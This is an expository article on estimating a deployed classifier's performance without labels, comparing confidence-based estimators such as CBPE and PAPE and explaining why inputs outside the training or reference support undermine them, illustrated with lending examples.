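# Flagging inputs outside a model's training support to complement confidence-based performance estimates

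## Monitoring a deployed model when the right answers arrive late

A machine learning model learns a rule from past examples, and an organisation then applies that rule to new cases. Model monitoring means checking, throughout the model's use, that it still works about as well as it did when its developers tested it. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring and found that it covers whole systems, from the pipelines that prepare the inputs to the business process that uses the output. One part of monitoring is checking predictive performance, or how often the model is right.

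Many of these models are classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. A binary classifier has two classes, such as "will repay this loan" and "will default". The right answer for an input is its label. Once the labels are available, monitoring performance is mostly counting errors. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts tomorrow's stock prices, whose errors anyone can measure a day later. For many other models, the labels take far longer to arrive, and for some they never do.

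### Why labels come late or never

In card fraud, the wait for the right answers lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period" and says it lasts months to years for insurance claims and years for some medical outcomes.

A loan can run for years before anyone knows how it ended, so banks shorten the wait by defining default over a fixed period. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) uses data from the Danish mortgage lender Nykredit and, in line with bank capital rules, counts only defaults within the next 12 months. A default can show up in the second month, but nobody can confirm a good borrower until the year is over. Early labels therefore overrepresent defaults.

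Late labels can make an alarm useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) let a simulated mental-health classifier deteriorate and set an alarm to go off once its precision had dropped more than 5% from the baseline. The alarm went off shortly after the decline began when labels were instant, but it never went off within the simulated period when labels arrived after realistic delays of months to years.

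Other labels never arrive. A lender sees repayment only from the people it lends to, and a court learns about reoffending only from the defendants it releases before trial. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the standard term for these, selective labels. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. For the American online lender LendingClub, Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, counts 390,644 applications in 2012 and 53,367 loans, so nobody observed repayment for the other 337,277. LendingClub made no loans that year to applicants with a FICO score (the usual American credit score) below 660, who accounted for 46% of applications. More years of records under the same policy would add no labels for these applicants.

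Acting on a prediction can also make its true label impossible to observe. A bank that renegotiates a loan because a model flagged it will not find out whether the borrower would have defaulted under the original terms. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 15 report missing or late labels as a problem and eight propose a remedy.

### What a monitor can watch in the meantime

Without labels, a monitor can still track a model's inputs, internal values and outputs. In a neural network, the internal values are the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. The outputs are the most direct basis for judging performance, because most classifiers return a probability along with the class.

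A confidence score is the probability that a model attaches to its own prediction. A model that gives an applicant a 30% chance of repaying predicts default, with a confidence of 0.7. (Some papers use the word for the probability of one fixed class, which would be 0.3 for repayment here. Either number gives the other.)

The score is useful only so far as it matches what happens, and calibration is the name for that match. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value s, a share s of the predictions with confidence s turn out correct:

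P(correct | confidence = s) = s

Developers check calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by bin size. Calibration always refers to a particular population. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that a model can be well calibrated on a population as a whole but poorly calibrated for a small group within it.

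Performance itself has several measures, and the common ones come from the confusion matrix, a count of predictions against outcomes. With repayment as the "positive" class, it looks like this:

| | Applicant repays | Applicant defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts repayment | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Model predicts default | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, (TP + TN) / n. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of predicted repayers who repay. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of actual repayers whom the model identifies, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accuracy alone can mislead when one class is rare, which is why Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, wanted to estimate the other metrics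 without labels too. At the German bank, 169 of the 4,000 accepted borrowers defaulted, so a model that predicted repayment for all of them would have been 95.8% accurate. Its precision and recall would also be high with repayment as the positive class, but its recall would be zero with default as the positive class.

Developers fit the model on training data. They calibrate the confidence scores and fit the monitors on reference data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. Reference data have to be separate because a model tends to do better on examples it has learned from. NannyML, a maker of monitoring software, warns in its documentation page *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)* that calibrating on training data biases the result. Production data are the inputs the model receives after deployment, usually without labels at the time. In their tests on US census data,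 Białek and colleagues separated the sets by year: 2015 for training, 2016 for reference, and 2017 and 2018 as production.

### How the data can shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it factors as

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x)

For a lender, p(x) describes who applies, and p(y|x) describes how likely an applicant with a given description is to repay rather than default. If a fixed model's performance changes and stays changed while the surrounding software works properly, the joint distribution p(x, y) must have changed.

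Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. NannyML gives the example of a lender whose applicants are 30% low-income, 50% medium-income and 20% high-income, with default rates of 30%, 10% and 5%. When the economy improves, the mix becomes 10%, 70% and 20%, but each group's default rate stays the same, so overall defaults fall from 15% to 11%. A model that has learned these rates predicts that everyone will repay, because each group is more likely to repay than to default. Its accuracy therefore rises from 85% to 89%.

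An ordinary input alarm would flag this shift in income even though the model has become more accurate. Financial firms commonly track the population stability index, which adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the groups, and Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual level for a significant shift. Here the index is 0.29. The example illustrates Białek and colleagues' complaint that input monitoring in general gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on performance.

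In concept shift, p(y|x) changes. Suppose the income mix stays at 30%, 50% and 20%, but rents rise and low-income borrowers now default 40% of the time. Accuracy drops from 85% to 82%, while the stability index stays at zero and the model's scores don't change. Solozobov tested label-free indicators on a public set of about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial shifts and hiding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The indicators detected covariate shift in every monitoring window but missed concept shift whenever the input distribution stayed the same. A better label-free detector would have missed it too, because nothing observable without labels had changed.

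Label shift is defined using the other factoring, p(x, y) = p(x|y) p(y). The share of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. In a recession the lender's default rate might double from 15% to 30%, while the mix of income groups among defaulters and the mix among repayers stay the same. The share of low-income applicants then rises from 30% to about 35%, and their default rate from 30% to 51%. Label shift therefore usually changes both p(x) and p(y|x), and monitoring inputs alone reveals only part of it.

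Real changes tend to combine covariate shift with a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, compared mortgages from Fannie Mae, the US housing finance company, before and after the financial crisis. The default rate fell from 2.88% for loans from 2006 to 0.58% for loans from 2010, mainly because banks had stopped lending to risky applicants, a covariate shift. Among borrowers with FICO scores below 706, the rate also fell, from 6.36% to 2.77%. But the model trained on the 2006 loans predicted 2.4% for that group in 2010, so borrowers who looked the same on paper had become somewhat riskier. The gap is small, and some of it may be error in the older model, but anyone watching only the falling default rate would have missed it.

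Estimating performance without labels requires an assumption about the shift, because p(y|x) can change undetected. CBPE and the more adaptive PAPE, two estimators that rely on confidence scores, can handle covariate shift while the scores stay calibrated, but both fail under concept shift. Covariate shift may change only the proportions of groups, as in the income example, where the model had seen plenty of applicants from every group. It can also introduce applicants of a kind that the training data never contained.

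### Scoring single inputs

A detector finds such inputs one at a time. It gives every input x a score S(x), higher for inputs that look less like the familiar data, and flags x when S(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Unfamiliar inputs are usually not available in advance, so a common choice for τ is the 95th percentile of the scores on a held-out sample of familiar data. The detector will then flag about 5% of familiar inputs, provided that they follow the same distribution as the sample.

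That 5% is the false positive rate, the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags. The true positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags. Raising τ lowers both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as τ varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) gives 0.5 as the value for an uninformative one.

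A detector whose AUROC is somewhat better than chance can still perform poorly at the threshold in use. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on synthetic network data in which some items came from classes absent from training. One detector had an AUROC of 0.61, but with the threshold set to pass 95% of the familiar items, it also passed 91.6% of the unfamiliar ones. Papers often report this kind of result as "FPR95", but they use the label in two ways. Cai and colleagues set the threshold to pass 95% of familiar inputs and report how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Other studies set it to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and report how many familiar ones the detector flags by mistake.

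When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 production inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 60% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 60 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones, so only about one flag in nine is right. The AUROC would be the same if unfamiliar inputs made up half the traffic, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that it can look too optimistic when they are rare. The area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure in that case because it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

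### A lender that has only met older applicants

Take an invented lender whose model uses a single input, the applicant's age. Its training data cover applicants aged 40 to 70, most of them over 55, and the reference data come from the same population. The fitted model is

P(repay) = sigmoid(0.15 (age − 45))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The model predicts repayment for applicants over 45 and default for those under 45. Suppose that its scores are well calibrated on the reference data.

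Later the lender advertises to a younger public, and the production data come to include applicants aged 20 to 30. The formula gives an answer for them as readily as for anybody else:

| Age | P(repay) | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | default | 0.98 |
| 25 | 0.05 | default | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.10 | default | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.32 | default | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.68 | repay | 0.68 |
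| 60 | 0.90 | repay | 0.90 |
| 65 | 0.95 | repay | 0.95 |
| 70 | 0.98 | repay | 0.98 |

The model has the same confidence, 0.95, in its predictions for a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. For the older applicant, that confidence is based on records of people of about the same age. For the younger one, it is based on a curve that the lender fitted to people at least 15 years older. If the lender follows the model, it will reject all the young applicants and never get their labels, so the model's accuracy on this group can only be estimated. If their ages are spread evenly from 20 to 30, the average confidence is about 95%. An estimate that treats confidence scores as probabilities of being correct would therefore put the accuracy at about 95% too, even though the curve was fitted only to older people.

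## How accuracy is estimated from a model's confidence

The 95% figure for the young applicants is the average of their confidence scores. This average is an unbiased estimator of accuracy on any data for which the scores are calibrated.

### Average confidence

Write s for the confidence of a prediction and p(s) for the distribution of confidence scores in production. If the scores are calibrated on the production data, then P(correct | s) = s. Multiplying both sides by p(s) and integrating over all scores gives

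∫ P(correct | s) p(s) ds = ∫ s p(s) ds

The left side is the model's accuracy and the right side is its average confidence. For a window of n production predictions, the estimate is therefore

estimated accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Kivimäki and colleagues published this proof in 2024. Until then, researchers had mostly used average confidence as a baseline for newer methods to beat, without explaining why it should work. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance over a window of n predictions is at most 1/(4n), so it gets closer to the true accuracy as the window grows. With 500 predictions, its standard deviation is at most about 2.2 percentage points.

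The proof requires the model to be calibrated in production, but developers can only check calibration on the reference data. In a simulation from the same paper, a model was well calibrated on the original data but not after the data shifted. The data had two features, and positive labels were likely only near a circle. The training data was 80% easy cases and 20% hard ones. The researchers then raised the share of hard cases to 60% without changing how labels depended on inputs. Before the shift, a logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, was 80% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.1%. The accuracy estimate based on its average confidence was off by 1.4 points. After the shift, its accuracy was 52% and the estimate was off by 27 points. For XGBoost, a tree-based model that can follow a curve, the estimate was off by about one point both before and after. Presumably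 the logistic regression had given easy and hard cases similar scores, which were right on average only for the original mix.

Across all the models and shifts in that simulation, the error of the estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the calibration error, so in practice the estimate's accuracy depends mainly on how well the model is calibrated.

### CBPE and the expected confusion matrix

A model's average confidence gives an estimate of its accuracy but of no other metric. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which Kivimäki and colleagues set out in their 2025 paper, extends the idea to every metric computed from the confusion matrix.

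It starts from the calibrated probability of the positive class, p. A positive prediction is a true positive with probability p and a false positive with probability 1 − p. A negative prediction is a false negative with probability p and a true negative with probability 1 − p. Adding these up over a window gives the expected count in each cell. Here is the calculation for five predictions:

| p | Prediction | TP | FP | FN | TN |
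|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | positive | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| 0.8 | positive | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| 0.6 | positive | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| 0.3 | negative | | | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | negative | | | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The metrics follow from the totals in the usual way:

- accuracy = (2.3 + 1.6) / 5 = 0.78
- precision = 2.3 / 3 = 0.77
- recall = 2.3 / (2.3 + 0.4) = 0.85
- F1 = 2 × 2.3 / (2 × 2.3 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.81

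The accuracy is the same as the average confidence, since the five confidence scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

The figures for recall and F1 are approximations because both metrics divide by an uncertain count, and the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values. Working through every possible combination of outcomes for the five predictions gives an expected recall of 0.87, compared with the approximate 0.85. The difference matters little in practice, since the average approximation error in simulations was already below 0.001 with 100 predictions. Kivimäki and colleagues recommend the exact calculation for small windows and the approximation for about 500 predictions or more.

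The exact calculation also yields confidence intervals. If the predictions are independent, the number of correct ones follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which generalizes the binomial distribution to trials that can have different probabilities of success. For the five predictions, the chance that all are correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 27%. The chance that exactly four are correct is 43%, exactly three 24%, and two or fewer 6%. A 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.4 to 1, which is too wide to be useful. If the window held 500 predictions, with each of the five scores appearing a hundred times, the interval would shrink to about 0.75 to 0.81.

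For recall, the algorithm goes through every possible pair of true-positive and false-negative counts, computes recall for each, and adds up the probabilities of pairs that give the same value. This takes on the order of n² steps.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated windows of 100 to 1,000 predictions, with 10,000 trials for each size. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. They drew the labels using the scores as probabilities, so the scores were calibrated by construction. The intervals account for uncertainty about which predictions turn out correct but not for error in the scores, so a badly calibrated model can produce a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

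### Other estimators

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts predictions instead of averaging their scores. The developer finds a threshold t on the reference data such that the share of predictions with confidence below t equals the share of wrong predictions. The estimated error in production is then the share of production predictions below the same threshold:

P_ref(s < t) = error on the reference data

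estimated error = P_prod(s < t)

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the reference data, and 10% of its reference scores are below 0.62. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) then uses 0.62 as its threshold. If 16% of the model's production scores are below 0.62, ATC estimates production accuracy at 84%. The scores need not be calibrated, and the predictions below the threshold need not be the wrong ones, but the share of scores below the threshold must still match the error rate in production.

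*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced ATC and tested it mainly on image classifiers. On natural variations of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 2.2 points on average, against 6.0 for average confidence. Both methods did much worse when the images showed subtypes of the known classes that were missing from the training data. On one such benchmark, the error rose from 4.0 to 14.5 points for ATC and from 10.5 to 26.1 for average confidence.

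In the simulations with two features, the ranking was reversed. With calibrated scores and data that a straight line could separate, average confidence was off by a mean of 1.3 points and ATC by 4.9. This is probably because neural networks for images tend to lose calibration when the data shift, whereas most of the simulated models kept it.

Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for a model that is over- or underconfident to begin with. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed fitting a regression that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in average confidence, using artificially shifted datasets with labels. A simpler version skips the regression and takes the two falls to be equal:

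estimated accuracy = reference accuracy − (average reference confidence − average production confidence)

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on the reference data with an average confidence of 93%, and its average confidence in production is 88%. Subtracting the 5-point drop in confidence from the reference accuracy gives an estimate of 85%, whereas average confidence alone would give 88%. When the scores are calibrated on the reference data, the reference accuracy equals the average reference confidence, so the two methods agree.

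In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) extended ATC and DoC to estimate the whole confusion matrix by treating positive and negative predictions separately. They compared the results with CBPE on three collections of chest X-rays. The extended ATC did best overall, while CBPE's estimates of precision and F1 were very inaccurate. CBPE depends on good calibration, but the networks were poorly calibrated, and the researchers did not recalibrate them because early trials had shown no clear benefit.

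Confidence optimal transport (COT) estimates a model's error as the Wasserstein distance between its predicted probabilities in production and the labels of the reference data (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*). This is the smallest average distance between predictions and labels over all ways of matching the two sets. With two classes, a prediction is 1 − p from a positive label and p from a negative one, where p is the predicted probability of the positive class.

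If 60% of the reference labels are positive, the same five predictions are matched to three positive and two negative labels. The closest matching has an average distance of 0.22 between prediction and label, which equals the error that average confidence gives. If 80% of the reference labels are positive, the prediction with p = 0.3 has to be matched to a positive label at a distance of 0.7, and the estimated error rises to 0.30. COT is more cautious than average confidence because it never estimates a lower error, but it requires the label shares to stay close to those in the reference data. Covariate shift often changes these shares, as it did in the income example.

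Importance weighting does not use confidence at all. It goes back to the reference data, where the labels are known, and counts each record more or less heavily according to how common such records are in production. The weight is the density ratio

w(x) = p_prod(x) / p_ref(x)

and the estimated accuracy is the average over the reference records of w(x) × (1 if the prediction was correct, 0 if not).

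Consider a second lender, whose model uses several inputs. Half of its reference applicants are under 50 and half are over, but in production 80% are under 50. The younger applicants get a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and the older ones 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the model is right about 80% of the younger group and 95% of the older one, its accuracy on the reference data is 87.5%. The weighted estimate for production is

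0.5 × 1.6 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.83

Under pure covariate shift with exact weights, this estimate is unbiased, but its variance can be high. When production data differs a lot from the reference data, a few records with large weights can dominate the estimate, and each of them counts as fully right or fully wrong.

### PAPE, step by step

Probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE) uses the density ratio to correct the calibration, and then proceeds as CBPE does. Białek and colleagues introduced it, and NannyML's *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE)* documents it for users. The steps are:

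1. Pool the reference and production records, marking each reference record 0 and each production record 1.
2. Train a classifier on the model's inputs to tell the two apart. Its output h(x) is the probability that a record with inputs x comes from production.
3. Convert h(x) into a density ratio for each reference record, w(x) = (n_ref / n_prod) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)), where n_ref and n_prod are the numbers of records.
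4. Fit a calibrator on the reference data that maps the monitored model's score to the probability of a positive label, giving each record the weight w(x).
5. Apply the calibrator to the production scores and fill in the expected confusion matrix.

Because of the classifier in the second step, the user doesn't have to specify which inputs have shifted. Suppose the second lender has 5,000 reference records, 2,500 from each age group, and a production window of 2,000 applicants, of whom 1,600 are under 50. Of the 4,100 people under 50 in the pool, 1,600 come from production, so a good classifier gives them h = 0.39. The odds h / (1 − h) are 0.64, and multiplying by 5,000 / 2,000 gives 1.6, the same weight as before. For the older group, h is 400 / 2,900 = 0.14, and the weight is 0.4.

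Now take 100 reference applicants to whom the model gave a score of 0.70, half of them under 50. Suppose 30 of the 50 younger ones repaid and 40 of the 50 older ones. Altogether 70 repaid, so the score is perfectly calibrated on the reference data and CBPE would use it as it stands. With the weights, the share who repay becomes

(30 × 1.6 + 40 × 0.4) / (50 × 1.6 + 50 × 0.4) = 64 / 100

PAPE therefore uses 0.64 for production applicants with that score. If the age mix at that score has shifted in the same way as the overall mix, and each age group repays at the same rate as before, 0.64 is correct and CBPE would have overstated the accuracy of these predictions by six percentage points.

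Recalibration does not change the monitored model. The recalibrated scores are used only to estimate performance, so the calibrator can reverse the order of two scores without affecting any decision. The procedure starts over for each production window because the mix of inputs can change.

PAPE and importance weighting use the same density ratios, but PAPE averages confidence scores while importance weighting averages the actual outcomes of reference records. If there is no shift and every prediction has a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.9, averaging the scores always gives 0.9, whereas averaging the outcomes of 100 reference records gives an estimate with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE never has the higher variance when there is no shift and exact weights are available, and they expect the same for small shifts. For large shifts,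 either method can have the lower variance.

### How calibration error limits the estimate

Białek and colleagues also give a bound on the error of the estimate. For each score v, let c(v) be the recalibrated probability of a positive label. Define the calibration error in production as

α = Σ P_prod(v) × |P_prod(positive | v) − c(v)|

where the sum runs over all scores. Then the estimated accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most α.

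The proof works through one score at a time. If c(v) is 0.03 too high, the estimated chance that a prediction with that score is correct is 0.03 too high for a positive prediction and 0.03 too low for a negative one. After averaging over the scores, the total error is at most the average size of the individual errors, and it is often smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel. The theorem does not cover F1, which is not an average over single predictions.

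The bound also holds for CBPE, with its own calibrator in place of c. But α is defined on production data, so it can't be computed while the labels are missing. A low calibration error on the reference data does not reliably indicate α unless the weights have corrected for the difference between the reference and production data.

### The US census experiment

The largest test of these estimators uses US census records. Białek and colleagues took five prediction tasks, such as income and employment, in each of the 50 states, and trained five common types of model on each of the 250 datasets. They dropped datasets with fewer than 6,000 reference records and models that did worse than random. That left 959 combinations of model and dataset, with 36,557 production windows of 2,000 records each. For each window, they compared the estimates with the performance calculated from the labels.

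An error of one percentage point can be large for a stable model and trivial for a volatile one. The researchers therefore divided each error by the standard error, the amount by which the metric varies between random reference samples of 2,000 records. A value of 1 means the estimates were off by one standard error on average.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
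| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| DoC | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Assuming no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| COT | 2.10 | – |

For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. PAPE's estimates would be off by just under 0.9 points on average, compared with about 1.4 for assuming no change. Some of this error is unavoidable, because even if a model's performance varied only by random fluctuation, assuming no change would still be off by about 0.8 standard errors on average. PAPE is fairly close to that level.

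PAPE's lead over CBPE is modest on this measure. The gap is wider for the root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. PAPE had an error of 1.28, compared with 1.40 for importance weighting and 1.75 for CBPE. Reweighting seems to help mostly by preventing occasional bad estimates. When accuracy moved by less than two standard errors, assuming that it had not changed gave a good enough estimate. PAPE's advantage was greatest when performance had changed a lot.

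Three of the paper's four authors work at NannyML, which offers PAPE in its software. ATC and DoC were also at some disadvantage on F1, because they were designed for accuracy and the researchers had to adapt them, so the comparison on accuracy is fairer. PAPE again had the lowest error in estimating accuracy in a second test, on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with built-in shifts that need not be covariate shifts. Its error was 1.52, much higher than on the census data, while assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an error of 2.11.

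The census windows came from the same states as the training data, two or three years later. Few of the people in them must have differed in kind from those in the reference data, so the experiment tests changing proportions much better than it tests new kinds of input.

### What has to hold

Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy in production is identifiable only if the assumptions, the labelled reference distribution and the production inputs together determine p(y|x) in production. In the recession example, label shift moved the mix of income groups to about 35% low, 47% medium and 18% high, and the model that predicts repayment for everyone is 70% accurate. If covariate shift had produced the same mix, the model would be 84% accurate. The inputs and the model's scores are identical in both cases, so CBPE, PAPE and importance weighting would estimate about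 84% in both. In the chest X-ray study, Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of patients with the disease from 5% to 95%, and every method they tested gave wrong estimates.

Apart from an unchanged p(y|x), the conditions are:

- The scores must be calibrated on the production data. For CBPE this means that the reference calibration carries over; for PAPE, that the weighted calibration is accurate.
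- PAPE and importance weighting need good density ratios, and so enough reference and production records. The requirement grows with the number of inputs, and Białek and colleagues say PAPE works best on low-dimensional data.
- The reference labels must be correct, because the calibrator will learn any errors in them.
- The Poisson binomial intervals require independent outcomes. If a factory closure makes many borrowers default together, the true uncertainty is larger than the interval.
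- The guarantees for the confusion matrix require that the same score always leads to the same prediction. A fixed cut-off, such as predicting repayment above 0.5, ensures this.
- The production inputs must lie within the reference support, the region of inputs that the reference data cover.

Białek and colleagues name the last condition as a limitation of their method. The density ratio divides by p_ref(x), so it is undefined where p_ref(x) is zero. NannyML warns users that PAPE "will likely fail" if the data shift to regions it has not seen. The reference data contain no records that PAPE could weight more heavily to represent the first lender's applicants aged 20 to 30, but the calibrator still converts those applicants' scores into probabilities. In their 2024 paper, Kivimäki and colleagues therefore advise anyone who expects such inputs to monitor the input data alongside any confidence-based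 estimate.

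## What it means for an input to lie outside the training support

The support of a probability distribution is the set of points around which the distribution puts some probability. A point x belongs to it if every ball around x, however small, has positive probability:

supp(p) = {x : p(B(x, r)) > 0 for every r > 0}

Here B(x, r) is the set of points within distance r of x. The definition uses balls because a continuous quantity takes any exact value with probability zero. For example, an applicant has zero probability of being exactly 52 years old, but 52 is still in the support of the first lender's training distribution, which runs from 40 to 70. Age 25 is outside the support because no training applicant can be within ten years of it. For a categorical input such as occupation, the support is the set of categories with positive probability.

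PAPE requires production inputs to lie within the reference support, but the reference data can still include kinds of applicants who no longer apply.

### What a finite sample can show

The lender has only a sample from the training distribution. If it has recorded a thousand ages, measured to the hour, almost every new applicant's age will fall between two of them. A monitor that treated every value absent from the sample as unsupported would therefore flag nearly everyone. It has to count some values between the recorded ages as supported too, and the data alone do not determine how large a gap it should fill.

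The Devroye–Wise estimator puts a ball of radius ε around every sample point and takes the union of the balls as the support. *Estimation of surface area* (2020) calls it universally consistent, which is a statement about the limit, as the sample grows and the radius shrinks. With a fixed sample, somebody has to choose ε. Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López (2023), in *On standardness*, give a minimum:

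ε > (2 ln n / (n δ ω))^(1/d)

where n is the sample size, d the number of inputs and ω the volume of a ball of radius 1. The constant δ describes how thin the distribution gets: any small ball centred in the support must hold a probability of at least δ times its volume.

For 1,000 ages spread evenly from 40 to 70, δ is 1/60 and the minimum radius is about five months. But most of this lender's applicants are over 55. If the density near age 40 is a tenth of what it would be with evenly spread ages, the minimum radius rises to 4.1 years, and the estimated support extends down to about age 36. The lender doesn't know δ and can only estimate it, and Cholaquidis and colleagues prove that no finite sample can decide whether a positive δ exists.

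Categories raise the same problem. An occupation code that is missing from 10,000 reference records may have probability zero, or it may have a probability of one in 100,000, in which case it would still be missing nine times out of ten. The lender can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 0.03%. *INSPECTRE* (2018) describes how researchers who estimate the number of categories avoid this problem by assuming that no category has a positive probability below some floor.

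### Zero density and low density

Papers often define "out of support" as the region where the training density is zero, as *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) does. This definition can fail to exclude any input. For example, a normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so if the training ages followed one with a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 6, a 25-year-old would be inside the support, although only about two applicants in 100 million would be that young. A more practical target is the level set, the region where the density is at least some cutoff c. *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels* (2012) treats finding the level set and finding the support as separate problems.

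More data from the same source will eventually help where the training density is low, but never where it is zero. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this for a finite set of candidate rules. If the training distribution gives every possible input some probability, enough examples will identify a rule that works on any fixed evaluation distribution. If it leaves some inputs out, learning can fail even when the support is infinite. For the lender, one rule might predict that repayment falls steadily as age decreases, while another predicts that it falls until age 40 and rises again below that. Both rules fit applicants aged 40 to 70 equally well, no matter how many the lender adds to the training data.

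Choosing between them requires an assumption about the curve. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives guarantees beyond the training region for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one region determine their values elsewhere. There is no reason to think that loan repayment is that smooth.

Importance weighting and PAPE can assign very large weights where the reference density is low. Suppose 2 of 10,000 reference applicants are under 40, but half of the production applicants are. Each of the two gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.0002 = 2,500, and together they account for half of the total weight in the importance-weighted estimate.

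Causal inference, which compares treated people with similar untreated people, has names for the two conditions. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) write e(x) for the probability that a person with characteristics x is treated. Population overlap requires 0 < e(x) < 1, and strict overlap requires η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. If we replace "treated" with "in production", e(x) is the output h(x) of PAPE's classifier. Population overlap keeps every weight finite, and strict overlap also caps the weights, at 19 when η = 0.05 and there are equal numbers of reference and production records. Two different normal distributions always have population overlap but never strict overlap, because their density ratio is unbounded in the tails.

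### Training support and reference support

The training support is where the model learned, and the reference support is where labelled outcomes have tested its confidence. They can differ because developers often collect the two datasets at different times, as Białek and colleagues did with the census records. That leaves four combinations:

| | Inside reference support | Outside reference support |
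|---|---|---|
| **Inside training support** | The model learned from such inputs, and labels have tested its scores on them. | The model may well be right, but no labels have tested its scores. |
| **Outside training support** | The model extrapolates, and labels show how well. | The model extrapolates, and no labels show how well. |

Suppose the lender runs a trial in which it lends to 1,000 applicants aged 20 to 30 regardless of the model's predictions. Of these, 70% repay, and the lender adds the results to the reference data. The model predicts default for all 1,000 with about 95% confidence, so it is right for only 30% of them. The young applicants have scores of 0.10 or lower, while nobody over 40 scores below 0.32, so a calibrator fitted to these data learns that such low scores go with a repayment rate of 70%. CBPE will then correctly estimate the model's accuracy on young applicants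 at about 30%. Białek and colleagues note that the monitored model need not be calibrated, since PAPE supplies the calibration, but PAPE can only do so where there are reference labels.

Suppose instead that the reference data come from a year in which the lender accepted only people over 50. The model learned from applicants in their forties and may predict their outcomes well. But everyone in the reference data scores at least 0.68, so when a 42-year-old scores 0.39, the calibrator has no outcomes near that score.

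The performance estimate therefore depends directly on the reference support. The training support matters indirectly, because a model's scores are more likely to be wrong where it had no training data. A monitor fitted only to the training data would get both cases wrong, flagging the young applicants after the trial and passing the 42-year-old.

A close parallel in ecology is the "area of applicability", which Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define as the area where a model's cross-validation error applies on average. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Meyer and Pebesma set the area's limit using distances between points in different test groups, so the area depends on both the training data and how the researchers tested the model. In 972 simulated mapping tasks, the error inside the area was close to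 the cross-validation error on average, and the error outside it was considerably higher.

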